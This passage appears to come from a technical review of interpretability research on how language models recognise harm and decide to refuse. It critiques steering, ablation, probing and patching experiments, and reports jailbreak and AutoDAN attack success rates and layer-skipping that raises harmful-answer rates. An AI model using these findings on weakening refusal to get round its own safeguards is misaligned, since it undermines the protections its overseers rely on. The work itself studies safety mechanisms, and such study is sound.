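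In their main test of independence, Wu and colleagues kept the refusal heads switched off and added the recognition axis to the hidden states of harmful prompts, raising its strength twentyfold. The replies became more explicit and toxic, but the refusal rate stayed at 0%. They conclude that recognising harm does not by itself produce a refusal.

The result can't show that refusal is independent of the recognition axis when the heads are on, because the researchers had selected the heads for their importance to refusal. If those heads normally read the harm signal and turn it into a refusal, switching them off would give 0% refusals however strong the signal was. The experiment does show that the axis has no other route to refusal that works without the heads.

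A second experiment tested that by leaving the heads on. The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous prompts that a model would normally read innocently, such as a question about how to silence someone, which usually gets advice on asking a noisy person to be quiet. They added the recognition axis and counted how many prompts the model now interpreted as harmful. Separately, they added the execution axis to harmless prompts from Alpaca and Guanaco, another set of ordinary conversations. The figures are percentages of all the prompts in each test:

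| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompts interpreted as harmful, no steering | 4 | 27 | 8 |
| Interpreted as harmful, recognition axis added | 42 | 74 | 96 |
| Interpreted as harmful and refused, recognition axis added | 4 | 69 | 90 |
| Alpaca prompts refused, execution axis added | 96 | 42 | 18 |
| Guanaco prompts refused, execution axis added | 64 | 6 | 28 |

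Without steering, the models refused none of the ambiguous prompts they interpreted as harmful, so adding the recognition axis caused the many refusals by Mistral and Qwen. This is expected if refusal uses the harm signal, and it contradicts the study's general claim that changing the recognition axis does not trigger refusal. Only Llama fits the claim. It usually wrote something dark with a warning, which may have been reasonable, since half of the prompts asked for stories or descriptions.

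The names of the axes fit Llama much better than Qwen. The recognition axis made Qwen refuse 90% of the ambiguous prompts, while the execution axis made it refuse only 18% or 28% of the ordinary ones. The two tests used different prompts, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the recognition axis was apparently better at triggering refusal, which makes it hard to describe the execution axis as the one that controls refusal in Qwen.

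Wu and colleagues also compared the angles of the two axes. In early layers the axes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9, and in deep layers they were close to right angles. The researchers interpret this as an early reflex that later separates into two independent mechanisms. But the way they built the axes favours a negative similarity. Let $D_{\mathrm{on}}$ be the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts with the refusal heads on, and $D_{\mathrm{off}}$ the same difference with them off. Then, approximately:

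$$v_{\mathrm{recognition}}\propto D_{\mathrm{off}},\qquad v_{\mathrm{execution}}\propto D_{\mathrm{on}}-D_{\mathrm{off}}$$

The formula for the execution axis subtracts the recognition axis, so the two point in opposing directions whenever $D_{\mathrm{on}}$ extends less far along the recognition axis than $D_{\mathrm{off}}$ does. The early pattern could therefore come from the subtraction, even if the model has no reflex.

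### One later layer can reverse the answer

In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) changed the computation after the harm signal had formed, without altering the signal itself. They studied versions of Llama 3 8B that save time by skipping some layers for some tokens. On a set of jailbreak prompts, layer skipping raised the rate of harmful answers from 8.33% in the ordinary model to 41.67% in a version called FlexiDepth.

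Running the skipped layers while the model processed the prompt reduced FlexiDepth's rate to 9.6%, compared with 36.4% when they ran only while it wrote the answer. Most of the lost safety therefore came from skipping layers on the prompt. In a further test on jailbreak prompts, restoring layer 18 or layer 20 during prompt processing cut the rate from 50.0% to 21.9%, while restoring layer 32 had no effect.

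Li and Harris then trained a linear probe at each layer, using the final token of the input. At layer 16, the probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had probe scores on the harmful side at layer 20 but still received harmful answers.

Next, they had the model process the same prompt with and without a single later layer. A later layer can't affect an earlier layer's hidden states for the same prompt, so the layer-16 score was identical in both runs. In one example, the probe strongly indicated harm in a request for a fake news report about a government disaster. The model refused when one later layer ran and wrote the report when that layer was skipped.

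Such reversals were rare. If each combination of a prompt and a layer counts as one case, skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. These seven cases show that a readable harm signal at layer 16 doesn't determine whether the model refuses. Another 170 refusals did not change, which suggests that the decision usually doesn't depend on any one later layer.

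These reversals don't show what the later layers do. They might convert the harm signal into a refusal, in which case skipping one would prevent the signal from leading to a refusal, even though refusal normally uses it. They might also extract information about the request that the earlier layers had not. The probe read the end of the input, where hidden states also reflect the model's inclination to refuse, so its score may not have measured recognition alone.

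Li and Harris also took the layer-16 hidden state at the final token of a request for a tutorial on exploiting login weaknesses and put it in place of the corresponding state in a request for a tutorial on repairing them. The model began by saying that it could not provide tutorials, then outlined how developers could make the repairs. Inserting the repair request's own state changed nothing, and a random vector of the same length did not produce the apologetic opening.

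The test is well designed because the inserted state came from a real prompt and the researchers ran both controls, but they report it for only one pair of prompts. The inserted state also contained everything the model had stored at that token, including any tendency to refuse, so the test can't show that information about harm caused the change.

### What steering and removal can establish

A direction that changes refusal when added need not be one that normally drives it, and a short calculation explains why. Let $R(h)$ be the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, given a hidden state $h$. For a small added vector $\alpha v$:

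$$R(h+\alpha v)\approx R(h)+\alpha\,(v\cdot\nabla R)$$

Here $\nabla R$ is the direction in which the refusal tendency rises fastest. Adding enough of any vector that points even partly along $\nabla R$ will increase refusal. A space with thousands of dimensions contains a great many such vectors, and most have nothing to do with harm.

Whether the model ordinarily relies on the direction also depends on how far apart real harmful and harmless prompts lie along it. Suppose harmful prompts lie 2 units further along $v$ than matched harmless ones, but the researcher has to add 10 units before the model refuses. If the formula holds over that range, the natural difference supplies only a fifth of the shift needed for refusal, and something else must normally provide the rest. Researchers should therefore report steering strength relative to the natural gap between the classes.

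The approximation also fails for vectors large enough to push hidden states beyond the range of ordinary prompts. This is a concern for the twentyfold amplification in Wu and colleagues' test and for the imperative feature that Klerings and colleagues added at every token. A weaker intervention makes a positive result more convincing but a negative one less so, because the intervention may have been too weak to have an effect, as may have happened with Aziz and colleagues' low-resource languages.

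A random vector of the same length is the minimum control, because adding any large vector can disrupt a model enough to change its replies. Wu and colleagues compared their steering results only with the unsteered model, so they can't distinguish the effect of each axis from this kind of disruption. Random vectors are a fairly weak control, though, because they are nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents. A stricter control would be a direction that separates two harmless groups of prompts, such as cooking and gardening, with a gap as large as the one between harmful and harmless prompts. If that direction also changed refusals, the effect would not be specific to harm.

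The outcome should also respond differently to harm and refusal, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion test.

To test whether refusal depends on the harm directions, Shah and colleagues removed all 55 from Llama at five layers and counted how many of 100 harmful requests received a safe reply. The number rose slightly, from 89 to 91, and removing only the dominant direction gave the same result. If refusal had depended on those directions, safe replies should have become less common.

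If removing a probe's direction leaves behaviour unchanged, that doesn't prove that the model doesn't use harm information, because the removal may have missed some of it. When the researchers removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained of the hidden states, average accuracy was still about 0.87. A fitted probe's direction, unlike a difference in means, doesn't contain the whole gap between the classes, so much of the signal can remain after the removal.

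Steering along the dominant direction had a much larger effect. At the best setting, all 100 replies were safe, and the success rate of AutoDAN attacks on Llama fell from 94% to 50%. On Qwen 2 7B, the attacks succeeded every time with or without steering. The Llama results illustrate the difference between the two kinds of experiment, since strong enough steering along a direction could change the model's replies even though the model apparently didn't need that direction.

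It is also unclear whether the intervention made requests look more or less harmful. It subtracted the dominant direction, but the calculation that produces this direction does not determine its sign. Subtracting it should make requests look less harmful, and so make refusal less likely, only if the direction points toward harm. The safety score doesn't settle this, because it measures whether replies were harmful and would count a confused or irrelevant reply as safe.

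A better experiment would swap naturally occurring values between matched prompts. For each harmful request and its harmless counterpart, the researcher would swap only the hidden states' positions along the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, much as Chang and colleagues did between models with the refusal direction. If this made the model more likely to refuse the harmless request and less likely to refuse the harmful one, while a swap along an unrelated direction on which the prompts differ equally did not, that would be good evidence that refusal uses the signal. If nothing changed, the researcher would need to repeat the test with directions from other tokens and other ways of reading the layer before concluding that refusal doesn't use the signal.
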